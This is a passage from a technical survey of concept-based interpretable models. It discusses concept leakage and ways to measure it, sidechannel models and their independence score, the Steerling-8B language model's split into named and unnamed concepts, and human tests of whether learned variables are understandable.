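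A method that is to learn the split therefore needs three things besides unlabelled observations:

1. **Something that rules out mixed variables.** This can be labels, a suitable auxiliary variable, filtered data sets or a justified restriction on the model. Altered pairs do this only for whole blocks.
2. **A link between the recovered variables and names.** *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) offers two ways to match learned variables to labelled concepts, one of them with guarantees for a limited number of examples. Once the variables are separate, this step may need few labels.
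3. **Evidence about the observer.** Someone must check that this particular person recognises the named property.

The theorems on labels, auxiliary variables and pairs address the first requirement, and the matching methods address the second. None of this work tests whether people understand the factors correctly, so the third requirement needs a different kind of experiment.

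## Leakage of opaque information into understandable variables

Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept bottleneck model with two named variables, one for the handwritten digit 4 and one for the digit 5. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues then used the two variables' scores to sort pictures of the other eight digits into even and odd. The sorting was significantly more accurate than guessing, even though the scores should have been useless for pictures that showed neither a 4 nor a 5.

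This result is the standard example of concept leakage, in which a named variable contains information about something other than the concept it is named for. It is evidence against the assumption that training can keep opaque factors out of the variables matched to understandable ones. The other eight digits stand in for opaque factors only because the model had no labels for them.

An encoder trained only on 4s and 5s still maps a 0 or a 7 to a pair of numbers, but its training does not determine which pair. If even and odd digits tend to get different pairs, a classifier can learn to tell them apart. Accurate concept predictions do not rule this out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) recounts a finding by Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), who used saliency maps to show that a model can predict a concept accurately while relying partly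 on features unrelated to it.

### Competing diagnoses

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute leakage to the use of continuous scores for yes-or-no concepts. In an example that Marconato and colleagues take from them, a model has to tell cats from dogs using only "tail" and "fur". Correct yes-or-no answers hardly help, since most cats and dogs have both. But if the model gave furry dogs a fur score of 0.97 and furry cats 0.93, both scores would round to the correct answer about fur, and the difference between them would still identify the species.

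Rounding every score to 0 or 1 does not fully prevent leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, write that leakage is weaker with yes-or-no variables but still occurs. For example, a detector can leak information by making more mistakes on one class than another. Suppose all the animals have tails, and a detector finds the tail on 99% of dogs but only 90% of cats. If the two species are equally common, guessing "cat" whenever it reports no tail, and "dog" otherwise, is right 54.5% of the time.

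In their 2022 paper on GlanceNets, Marconato and colleagues instead attributed leakage to a shift between training and test data. Some factors stay almost fixed during training but vary when the model is in use. A concept bottleneck model cannot detect that the resulting pictures are unfamiliar, so it encodes them in the variables it has. They add that leakage requires these factors to be statistically dependent on the ones that varied during training. They conclude that more labels increase leakage, because a variable that matches its own factor more closely also reveals more about any factor correlated with it. The digits fit this account, since a picture of a 3 cannot also be a picture of a 4. The dSprites test in the same paper fits less well, because leakage was much greater than with the digits even though position was independent of shape, size and rotation.

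By 2023, Marconato and colleagues had diagnosed leakage more generally, as a failure to separate the two groups of factors. If the variables for tail and fur respond only to tail and fur, as condition D1 requires, they contain no information about the shape of the muzzle, so they can be continuous without helping anyone tell cats from dogs. This diagnosis covers both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, but it does little to explain why an encoder trained on correct labels fails to keep the factors apart. The earlier diagnoses still help explain that, because continuous scores can carry extra information, and unfamiliar pictures are one case in which it leaks in.

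### Leakage as a gain in prediction

The 2023 paper also gives a formal definition. Suppose a label Y depends only on the factors that the named variables M_J are supposed to exclude, written G₋I. For example, M_J might stand for a figure's shape and size, while Y says which corner of the picture the figure is in. The experimenter freezes the encoder and forces the excluded factors to new values, which breaks any correlation with the understandable factors due to a common cause. Two predictors then compete. One sees the picture x only through M_J, and the other sees nothing and can learn only how common each label is. Leakage is the difference between their best average log-likelihoods:

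Λ = max E[log q(y | x)] − max E[log r(y)]

Here q is the predictor that uses M_J and r is the uninformed one. Log-likelihood is higher when a predictor assigns a higher probability to the correct label. With two equally common labels, r scores −1 bit per picture. If M_J lets q give the correct label a probability of 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and 0.1 in the remaining case, q scores about −0.47 bits per picture, so the leakage is about 0.53 bits.

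Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage lies between two quantities:

I(M_J; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G₋I; Y)

The mutual information I(A; B) is the average reduction in uncertainty about B from learning A. The upper bound holds because Y depends only on the excluded factors, so no encoding of the picture can reveal more about Y than those factors do. The lower bound holds because the best predictor can use everything that M_J reveals about the label. If the encoder always gives a picture the same code, leakage equals the lower bound. If the encoder adds random noise, the definition averages the predictions over many possible codes for the same picture, which can raise leakage above the lower bound.

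### Zero leakage with an opaque bit still present

The preprint goes one step further and claims that leakage can be zero only if M_J contains no information at all about the excluded factors. It bases this on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem according to which processing a signal cannot add information about its source. From this theorem the preprint derives

I(M_J; Y) ≥ I(M_J; G₋I)

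By the theorem, the sign should be ≤ instead. The label is computed from the excluded factors, so M_J can contain at most as much information about the label as about those factors.

For example, suppose the excluded factors are two independent fair coin flips, a and b, and the label is a. A variable that should contain only the figure's size also contains a copy of b. Knowing b does not help predict a, so the leakage is zero. But the variable contains one bit of information about the excluded factors, so the preprint's inequality would require 0 ≥ 1.

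The journal version, which Marconato and colleagues revised in October 2023 and published that November, repeats the mistaken step. Neither bound depends on it. The paper's next result, that a representation with no information about the excluded factors has zero leakage, still holds, as does its corollary that aligned representations do not leak. Only the converse fails, so the named variables may contain opaque information even when leakage is zero.

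A stronger test would use the complete combination of excluded factors as the label, because testing each factor separately can miss leaked information. Suppose the variable is 1 when flips a and b differ and 0 when they agree. It doesn't help predict either flip alone, but it contains one bit of information about the pair. The stronger test is difficult when factors are opaque, because the experimenter would need to know all their values.

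A positive result doesn't have this problem. If the named variables predict even one label that depends only on excluded factors, information has leaked.

### What the rejection step protects

In 2022, Marconato and colleagues repeated the digit experiment and added the dSprites test, in which position was almost constant during training. They compared a concept bottleneck model, a complete GlanceNet, and a GlanceNet without the step that rejects unfamiliar pictures. Their leakage score, 2 × |accuracy − ½|, is 0% for guessing between two equally common classes and 100% for perfect accuracy. The accuracies in the table follow from this formula, assuming the two classes were equally common in both tests.

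| Model | Leakage, digits | Implied accuracy | Leakage, dSprites | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | About 28% | 64% | 80% | 90% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | About 30% | 65% | 98% | 99% |
| Complete GlanceNet | About 2% | 51% | Negligible | About 50% |

Without the rejection step, GlanceNets leaked at least as much as the concept bottleneck model, even though they achieved better alignment in the paper's other experiments. Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment and disentanglement alone are not enough to prevent leakage and that rejection is critical.

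Marconato and colleagues illustrate the rejection step with a model trained on 4s and 5s. It rejects a 3 because the 3's code is far from the typical codes of both digits, and it rejects an 8 because the decoder reconstructs it badly. They set the thresholds to include 95% of the training examples, so the model can also reject some 4s and 5s.

In the tests, every rejected picture got a random label. The complete GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, which accounts for most of its low score. Without rejection, the leakage across all the digits was 30%. At that rate, the accepted 15% would have produced an overall score of 0.15 × 30%, or 4.5%. The measured score was about 2%, which still corresponds to a leakage of roughly 13% among the accepted pictures.

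For dSprites, Marconato and colleagues report that the two groups of positions can be separated in the GlanceNet's five latent variables, just as in those of the concept bottleneck model. Rejection stopped the classifier from using this information but did not remove it from the representation. The 2023 definition measures what the best predictor could extract from M_J, so a model that withholds its prediction but still displays its named variables would leak as much as one without rejection.

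The protection therefore came from the rejection step, not from dividing the latent variables into an understandable and an opaque group. Removing only that step brought leakage on the digits back to about 30%. Opaque variables were unlikely to help in this test, because a model trained only on 4s and 5s has no opportunity to learn what distinguishes a 0 from a 7.

Refusing to answer is sensible when an input is unfamiliar, but it does not reduce leakage from familiar inputs, such as ordinary pictures of cats and dogs.

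### Measuring leakage in ordinary data

Koh and colleagues judged their bottleneck partly by how accurately it predicted the labelled concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Almudévar and colleagues (2025), argues that training variables to predict concepts does not create a bottleneck. To predict a concept well, a variable must contain information about it, but it can contain other information too. Let C be the correct label for fur and Z the learned variable. Accurate prediction needs a high I(Z; C). A real bottleneck also needs a low I(Z; X | C), the information that Z still contains about the picture once the correct label is known. The scores of 0.97 for dogs and 0.93 for cats predict fur accurately, but they fail this second requirement because they also distinguish dogs from cats.

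Joint training makes leakage worse by rewarding it. If one network is trained to predict both whether an animal has fur and what species it is, encoding extra information about the species in the second decimal of the fur score improves species accuracy and barely reduces fur accuracy. Training the final classifier on the correct concept labels instead of the learned scores removes this incentive.

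Two information-theoretic measures appeared in the same year. Makonnen and colleagues measure how much the learned concept variables encode beyond the specified concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores, one for concepts-task leakage and one for interconcept leakage. The distinction is easiest to see in the form Espinosa Zarlenga gives it, where Ĉᵢ is the learned variable for concept i and Cᵢ is its correct label:

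task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
interconcept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Suppose correct fur labels provide 0.2 bits about the species because a few of the dogs are hairless. If the learned fur score provides 0.5 bits, the remaining 0.3 bits are task leakage. If the score also provides more information about whiskers than the correct fur label does, there is interconcept leakage too. Subtracting the information in the correct label, like the intervention in the 2023 definition, avoids counting real-world correlations as leakage. But subtraction works with ordinary data, where the factors can't be set to new values.

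The subtraction can also miss leakage. A poor fur score might convey only 0.1 of the 0.2 bits in the correct label and add 0.1 bits from the shape of the muzzle, so the difference would be zero. The learned variables are usually continuous, and each may consist of many numbers, so researchers must estimate these amounts of information or use proxies for them.

A larger gap is that neither inequality detects opaque information that is unrelated to both the task and the other concepts. For example, the variable s + 0.5t mixes a figure's size, s, with its texture, t. If texture is unrelated to the class, adding it makes the variable a noisier predictor of the class, so the measured task leakage is not positive. But if a classifier gives this variable a weight of 3, changing the texture from 0 to 1 will still change the classifier's score by 1.5 points, and the change will appear in the explanation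 as an effect of size.

### The case for tolerating leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that efforts to eliminate leakage unrealistically assume that the labelled concepts include everything the task requires. In symbols, I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the picture X adds almost nothing about the answer Y once the concepts C are known. This assumption fails if, for example, a model has to recognise reptiles and nobody labelled "scales". Labels are expensive, and designers cannot foresee every concept that a future task will need. A model restricted to incomplete concepts must lose accuracy, but letting other information through can prevent that loss.

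The proposal is to permit "benign leakage", which keeps the extra information without preventing users from correcting concepts. It divides each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction overwrites, and a residual part Rᵢ, and has two conditions. Under sufficiency, the residual parts together supply whatever the labelled concepts leave out about the answer. Under localization, C̄ᵢ contributes as much to predicting the answer, given the rest of the representation, as the correct label would contribute given the other labels:

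sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The second condition is hard to optimise directly. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a training penalty for wrong answers when every concept has been set to its correct value, and expects this to produce localization because networks tend to learn simple solutions. Keeping information about a concept only where corrections are applied is simpler than storing another copy elsewhere.

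The main experiments used the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model combined the 22 named variables with 500 unnamed ones, a sidechannel. With the new penalty, it identified 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck model whose final classifier learned from correct concept labels. The two models recognised concepts almost equally well. The probability of ranking a picture with a concept above one without it was 93.7% for the model with unnamed variables and 93.9% for the bottleneck model. Correcting concepts also improved the leaky model's answers.

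Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two copies of the ordinary bottleneck model trained from different starting points (4.45). Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model should not count as interpretable if the ordinary one does by these measures.

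These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections. They don't show that leakage is always safe, and Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't claim that it is. Without the penalty, some leaky models, including one with a large set of unnamed variables, hardly responded to corrections when the concepts were incomplete.

The experiment with 500 unnamed variables is also weaker evidence about the named ones than it first appears. Espinosa Zarlenga counts information in a sidechannel as leakage, but a reader of the 22 named variables is affected only by what gets into those variables. The extra accuracy could come entirely from the other 500, in which case the experiment supports keeping opaque information separate, as the proposed split would. Concept embedding models are a closer test, because they represent each named concept as a long list of numbers that can also contain other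 information. Espinosa Zarlenga cites results in which these models respond to corrections about as well as, or better than, models with very little leakage.

Localization does not guarantee that a named variable is free of opaque information either. C̄ᵢ could contain the correct concept and also a copy of everything in Rᵢ. The copy adds no information once Rᵢ is known, so the formal condition still holds. But C̄ᵢ, considered alone, would change when an opaque factor changed, which violates D1.

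Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation should account for the correct answer or for the model's prediction. Critics of leakage object that people who see only the concepts cannot reconstruct the model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with incomplete concepts no model can fully explain its predictions, leaky or not, and that a partial explanation is still useful. The first point is true of the correct answer, since fur and a tail are not enough to explain why an animal is a cat. It is less convincing as a claim about the model. If a classifier uses only accurate yes-or-no values for fur and tail, those values and their weights fully explain its score, even if its answers are poor. A leaky classifier may give better answers for reasons that the explanation omits. Which is preferable depends on whether the user mainly needs a correct answer or needs to check how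 the model reached it.

A follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote accepts that extra information can be useful but finds a problem with storing it separately. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that correcting a concept usually leaves the unnamed variables as they were, even if they contain related information. The classifier then receives a corrected concept together with traces of the original mistake. Their model learns how the named and unnamed variables vary together and updates both. For one variable of each kind, the change is

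change in unnamed variable = (covariance / variance of named variable) × change in named variable

If the covariance between the named and unnamed variables is half the named variable's variance, raising the named variable by 2 raises the expected value of the unnamed one by 1. This update makes the variables more consistent, but the user still can't tell from it what the unnamed variable means. Marcou and colleagues report that their model predicted better than competing models on several tasks with incomplete concepts, and that corrections remained effective.

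These experiments do less to answer the critics' safety argument. A leaky variable may encode a coincidence in the training data, such as a background that usually accompanies one species, and the model may fail when the coincidence disappears. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this concern legitimate but treats such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks, and also acknowledges that leakage can make corrections much less effective when the data change. The main bird experiments removed concepts from the model's vocabulary but kept the same kind of pictures, whereas Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage by showing a model digits it had never seen.

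## Models that keep an opaque channel

Leakage puts extra information into named variables. A designer can instead give that information its own unnamed variables. According to the last of the five premises, a person can still communicate with such a model if the unnamed variables do not affect its prediction, or if someone can measure how much they do.

GlanceNets use their unnamed variables to reconstruct the image but not to compute the class scores, so information the concepts miss cannot improve the prediction. If the list of concepts is incomplete and the designer cannot afford more labels, the only way to recover the lost accuracy is to add a sidechannel, which lets the predictor use unnamed variables too.

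Marcou and colleagues measured the loss by shortening two concept lists, from 112 to 22 concepts for 200 bird species and from 85 to 9 for 50 animal classes.

| What the predictor receives | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, animals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct concept labels only | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Predicted yes-or-no concepts only | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Predicted concepts and 20 unnamed variables | 68.2% | 91.8% |
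| Anything an ordinary network extracts from the picture | 64.8% | 92.5% |

For the animals, a linear predictor given the correct labels for all nine concepts was right only 76.2% of the time. Every picture of a class has the same nine labels, and a linear predictor can distinguish any two different sets of labels, so most of the errors presumably come from classes that share all nine. The model with unnamed variables scored far higher, which suggests that it used information the nine concepts do not contain.

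For the birds, by contrast, correct labels for the 22 concepts would have given 84.9% accuracy, so most of the bottleneck model's errors came from failing to recognise the concepts in the picture. A sidechannel can compensate for these errors as well as for missing concepts, so the accuracy it adds overestimates how much the concept list leaves out.

### Switching the sidechannel off

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A prediction has representation interpretability if it depends only on information that people can interpret, which Debot and Marra take to be the named concepts. A model has functional interpretability if people can follow the rule that turns its variables into an answer, such as a weighted sum or a short list of logical rules.

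A model can have understandable inputs without an understandable computation, and vice versa. For example, a linear predictor might put all its weight on one unnamed variable that already encodes the answer. Anyone can follow the sum, but it doesn't explain the answer. A neural network that receives only named concepts has clear inputs, but nobody can follow how it combines them.

To measure representation interpretability, Debot and Marra compare a model's predictions with the sidechannel on and off. Let x be the picture, c the concepts, z the sidechannel and y the answer. Summing over all values of c and z, the two predictions are

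on: p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)
off: p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z) · p(y | c, z)

When the sidechannel is switched off, its value z no longer depends on the picture, but nothing else changes. The model instead uses either typical sidechannel values from its training data or a fixed value learned for this purpose. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer with the sidechannel on and off. If switching it off changes 400 answers out of 1,000, the SIS is 60%.

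A score from 1,000 cases is only an estimate, and Debot and Marra give its 95% confidence interval as 58% to 62%. The formula they cite, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a wider one. It limits the probability of an error of at least ε in a sample of n cases to 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.689 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

The interval is therefore about 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of 2 points would require roughly 4,600 cases.

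Chance agreement also raises the score. Suppose a model judges whether faces are young, relies entirely on its sidechannel and answers "young" for 80% of them. With the sidechannel off, it can't tell the faces apart, so it gives the same answer for all of them. If that answer is "young", the SIS is 80%, even though the model doesn't use the concepts. A high score therefore means little without comparing it to the score that a constant answer would get.

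### When the concepts suffice but the predictor does not

A model may need its sidechannel even if the named concepts contain everything relevant to the task. Debot and Marra show this with the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. For example, suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Let c₁ and c₂ be 1 when the corresponding switch is up and 0 when it is down.

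The two switch positions determine whether the light is on, but a linear predictor cannot compute the light's state from them. It predicts "on" when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is positive. The light is on when exactly one of c₁ and c₂ is 1, which requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The light is off when both are 0 or both are 1, which requires b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no choice of weights and bias satisfies all four conditions.

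Two unnamed variables are enough to solve the problem. Let z₁ be 1 when only the first switch is up, and z₂ be 1 when only the second is. The predictor can output "on" whenever z₁ + z₂ exceeds 0.5, without using the named concepts, and always be correct. If the four combinations of switches are equally common, each unnamed variable averages 0.25. With the sidechannel off, each is held at its average, so the sum is always 0.5 and the model always outputs "off". This matches its original output in two of the four cases, so the SIS is 50%.

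People can easily understand everything in this sidechannel, which holds the idea "only the first switch is up" in a variable without a name. A low SIS is therefore evidence that the prediction depends on unnamed variables, but not that it depends on opaque factors.

The XOR example also separates the SIS from an older measure, the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues. This score divides the information that the concepts give about the answer by the information that the concepts and the picture give together:

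completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here the concepts determine the answer, so both quantities are 1 bit and completeness is 100%. Completeness shows whether the concepts could support the prediction, while the SIS shows whether this model's predictions would stay the same without the sidechannel. A designer deciding whether to collect more labels needs to know the completeness, and a user trying to follow an answer needs to know the SIS.

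A sidechannel can remain opaque even when its output is readable. In one design that Debot and Marra discuss, an opaque network generates a logical rule for each picture, and the model applies the rule to the named concepts. If all five concepts are present, the network might generate "yes if all five are present", "yes if the first is present" or just "yes". A user can read any of these rules, which all give the same answer, but can't see why the network chose it. If the rule is just "yes", the concepts have no influence on the answer.

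### Paying for less reliance

Training can discourage the use of a sidechannel. Debot and Marra add a penalty with an adjustable weight for the difference between the predictions in the two modes. They tested it on about 200,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA, where the models predicted whether a face was labelled male, young or attractive from the remaining attributes. In a second task, the models added two handwritten digits, with each digit's identity as a concept.

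Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their sidechannels, even on the addition task, where flexible predictors could have computed the sum from the concepts alone. With the penalty, these flexible models reached high accuracy without relying on the sidechannel.

On the photographs, the most accurate linear model trained with the penalty scored 84.75%, against 84.94% for the most accurate one trained without it. The penalty made the weights a much more informative explanation of the model's answers. The large weights for "young" belonged to concepts such as grey hair, whereas many of the largest belonged to unnamed variables without the penalty. Correcting concepts also improved the answers more in models trained with the penalty.

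The linear models did much worse on addition, for the same reason as in the XOR example. They were accurate only when they depended on the sidechannel, and very inaccurate when they didn't. Debot and Marra avoided this trade-off by giving one model logical rules extracted from a decision tree. That model was nearly perfect on both accuracy and SIS, so the named concepts had held enough information and the linear form of the other predictors had caused the trade-off.

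The SIS of the unpenalised models may exaggerate how much their ordinary predictions depended on the sidechannel. Models trained with the penalty learned a value to use when the sidechannel was off, but for the others Debot and Marra generally used an average of the sidechannel values from training. A neural predictor may never have received an input like that average and may respond to it erratically, so some of the changed answers could be due to the unfamiliar input.

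### Correcting a concept when the residual stays the same

When a user corrects a concept, the model of Marcou and colleagues also updates the unnamed variables, which an ordinary sidechannel would leave unchanged. It calculates the update in log-odds. Suppose the model gives a picture a 20% probability of showing fur, or −1.39 in log-odds, and the user says that there is fur. The model replaces this probability with the 95th percentile of the fur probabilities it produced on the training pictures, because 100% would be infinite in log-odds. If the 95th percentile is 98%, the new value is 3.89, an increase of 5.28. An unnamed variable whose covariance with fur is half of fur's variance then rises by half as much, 2.64. If it started at −1, a probability of 27%, it would end at 1.64, or 84%.

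With 20 unnamed variables, this model passed 90% accuracy on the birds once users had supplied all 22 correct concepts. The learned covariances alone did not guarantee this result. When Marcou and colleagues increased the number of unnamed variables to 500 and trained without a penalty for wrong answers after correction, correcting concepts hardly changed the accuracy, because the predictor could rely almost entirely on the unnamed variables. Adding the penalty restored the effect of corrections with both 20 and 500 unnamed variables.

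Marcou and colleagues also describe how the update can fail. The model learns a separate covariance for each picture. Across a collection, fur and some unnamed variable may both be high for bears and low for fish, yet their covariance for any single picture may be close to zero. Correcting fur would then leave the unnamed variable where it was.

### A language model with named and unnamed concepts

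Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters that applies similar ideas. Guide Labs built the model and describes its design in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The model writes text by filling in blocks of 64 masked tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas most language models produce one token at a time.

For each position in the text, the network computes a hidden state h, a long list of numbers from which a final linear layer scores every possible next piece of text. Steerling-8B divides h into three parts before this last step:

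h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts. The unknown part, u, is a weighted sum of directions for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model develops during training. The remainder, ε, is whatever k and u don't capture. In later training, the model used at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position.

Because the last layer is linear, the score of a token y is the sum of three contributions:

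score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y is the list of weights for that token. As Madsen and colleagues stress, this involves no approximation. But the equation would hold equally well for concept directions chosen at random, since the remainder is defined as whatever completes the sum. Evidence that the known and unknown concepts are useful therefore has to come from how training shapes them and how small the remainder is.

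An automatic annotator first labels each passage of the training text with concepts. The model learns to activate each known concept somewhere in every passage labelled with it. The unknown part then learns to reproduce what is left of h after the directions of the correctly labelled concepts are subtracted. In one dimension, if h is 10 and the labelled concepts add up to 6, the target for the unknown part is 4. If the known part also comes to 6 but the unknown part reaches only 3.5, the remainder is 10 − 6 − 3.5 = 0.5. Randomly dropping the remainder during training discourages the model from depending on it.

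A further penalty reduces the covariance between the known and unknown parts. This prevents the unknown part from simply copying a named concept, but it still allows nonlinear overlap. In the staircase example, a variable that records whether exactly one switch is up has no covariance with either switch, yet the two switches determine it completely. Madsen and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that linear overlap is what would distort the contributions, since the parts are added together and scored linearly. This is reasonable for dividing up a score, but the unknown part may still contain information about the named concepts.

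The separation was also unstable. The measured overlap rose sharply in the last third of the main training run. It fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during a second stage with a revised penalty, then rose to 2.86 when the company trained the model to follow instructions.

### How much of the prediction the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a prediction by the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign:

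concept share = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The average share was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after the second stage and 89.3% after instruction training. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they do not measure how much of the prediction comes from named concepts alone. A model in which named concepts contributed 1 point and unnamed concepts 8 would get the same share as one with the numbers reversed, although a person could understand far more of the second model's prediction.

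The share tended to grow with the amount of computation used in training, both in models of Steerling's type and in ordinary left-to-right language models fitted with the same concept layer. Where this growth would stop is less clear. For Steerling's type, a curve based on computation alone levels off at 100% but explains only about half of the variation between models. A curve that treats model size and training data separately explains 88% of the variation and levels off at about 86%. Steerling-8B reached 87.6% before instruction training, between the first curve's forecast of 91.5% and the second's of 84.4%. If the second curve, which fits better, holds for larger models, more than a tenth would still remain outside the share.

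To estimate how much the concept layer reduces capability, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computation. They found a small, fixed shift in the curve relating performance to computation, and no penalty that grew with scale. These models were much smaller than Steerling-8B, and the smallest were an unfair test because the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million-parameter size, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

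Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, ranged from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so these scores cannot isolate the concept layer's effect on performance.

Guide Labs also tried training a smaller model without the remainder. Its concept share rose to 100% because only the known and unknown concepts were left. This undermines the concept share as a measure of understanding, since the share reached its maximum without anyone understanding more of the model. The model also lost enough capability that the company kept the remainder in Steerling-8B. That loss suggests that the remainder contains something useful, even though training pushes it towards zero.

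A more direct test of the known part is to add a concept's direction to the network and see whether the concept appears in the text. After the main training run, this often failed for less frequent concepts. Roughly a third never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added the direction. The second training stage therefore also trained the network to respond to these additions. A language model rated the text on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average score for the chosen concept's presence rose from 1.07 to 1.25, while the score for writing quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Guide Labs ran all the tests of Steerling-8B described here.

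### What a small share can hide

A small contribution can decide which of two closely scored words is more likely. Suppose Steerling-8B is choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" as the next word. The known and unknown concepts together contribute 10 points to each word, all of them positive. The remainder adds 0.5 to "safe" and subtracts 0.5 from "unsafe". The concept share is 10/10.5, or about 95%, for both words, but the remainder alone makes "safe" more likely. If these are the only two options, the one-point difference gives "safe" a probability of 73%.

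Averages over many inputs raise a similar problem. If a model that reads x-rays has an SIS of 98% on 1,000 patients, the sidechannel changed the answer for 20 of them. Those 20 might be unrelated borderline cases or every patient with a particular rare fracture. The score would be the same, but in the second case the doctor would have no usable explanation for any diagnosis of that fracture.

The last premise requires only that someone can measure the effect of the opaque part, which the SIS and the concept share both do in some way. Communication also requires that the effect be small in the decisions that matter to the person, and an average SIS or concept share cannot establish that. Nor would a large effect prove that communication is impossible, since the unnamed variables may contain ideas as simple as the position of two light switches.

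Steerling's three-part sum allows a better check on individual predictions. A user can subtract the remainder's contribution from every token's score and see whether the same token still ranks first, then repeat the test with the unknown concepts also removed. In the example above, removing the remainder leaves "safe" and "unsafe" tied at 10 points, which a user would not expect from a concept share of 95%.

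## Testing understandability with people

Removing the remainder from one of Steerling-8B's predictions can show whether the answer depends on it, but not whether a reader knows what the concept names refer to or whether the variables behave as the reader would expect. Alignment measures do not test this either, because they compare learned variables with labels rather than with people's understanding.

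Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018), in *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, propose a typical measure of this kind. For each labelled attribute, it finds the learned variable with the most information about that attribute and scores how well a simple linear relation predicts the attribute from it. On handwritten digits labelled by identity and thickness, their better method scored 95.2%, compared with 83.3% for an earlier one. They also propose involving an expert, but only to label the examples that their method picks as most helpful. The paper does not test whether the expert can understand the resulting variables.

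Adel and colleagues define interpretability as a simple relationship to something we can understand. Their score measures how simple the relationship is, but not whether we can understand the thing it relates to. If the random seeds were recorded and used as labels, even a variable that tracked the random grain on dSprites figures would score very well.

Testing understanding directly requires deciding what counts, and the word covers at least four abilities. Take a variable that tracks a figure's size and feeds a classifier:

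- Recognising examples means telling pictures with a high value from pictures with a low one.
- Naming means coming up with "size" or something equivalent.
- Predicting the effect of a change means knowing that a higher value will give a larger figure when the decoder rebuilds the picture.
- Foreseeing the model's behaviour means using the variable to anticipate what the classifier will answer.

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, the person who saw only small figures and named the fractional part of s + 0.5 "size" could sort those figures correctly but could not predict the effect of every change in size.

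### Picking out the intruder

An early test of recognition used topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics. A topic assigns a probability to every word. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues showed online workers six words at a time and asked them to find the one that didn't belong. Five were among the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth was improbable in that topic but common in another. Given "violin, orchestra, tractor, symphony, tenor, concerto", most people would pick "tractor". If a topic has no recognisable theme, people can only guess, and are right about one time in six.

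Chang and colleagues compared several kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. Models that predicted unseen text better sometimes had less coherent topics. Finding the intruder shows that a person recognises what the other words have in common, even if they cannot name the theme. It does not show why the model assigned a particular document to that topic.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a comparable forced-choice test for units, the individual variables inside an image network. Participants see pictures that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new pictures activates it more, so guessing gives 50%. Participants did no better with larger models than with smaller ones, nor did more training data, different architectures or different training methods improve their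 results. The paper concludes that better performance does not automatically make a model more interpretable and that designers have to aim for interpretability.

The test assumes that a network stores each feature in one unit. If a network spreads "striped" over twenty units, each unit may look confusing even though people recognise stripes easily. A low score is therefore evidence about the unit, not about the factors behind the pictures.

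### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people can predict how changing a learned variable affects the output. Participants saw two pictures produced by the same decoder and tried to make the second match the first by moving a slider for each learned variable. On dSprites, the pixels active in both pictures had to make up at least 90% of those active in either. Participants could skip a target after 30 seconds.

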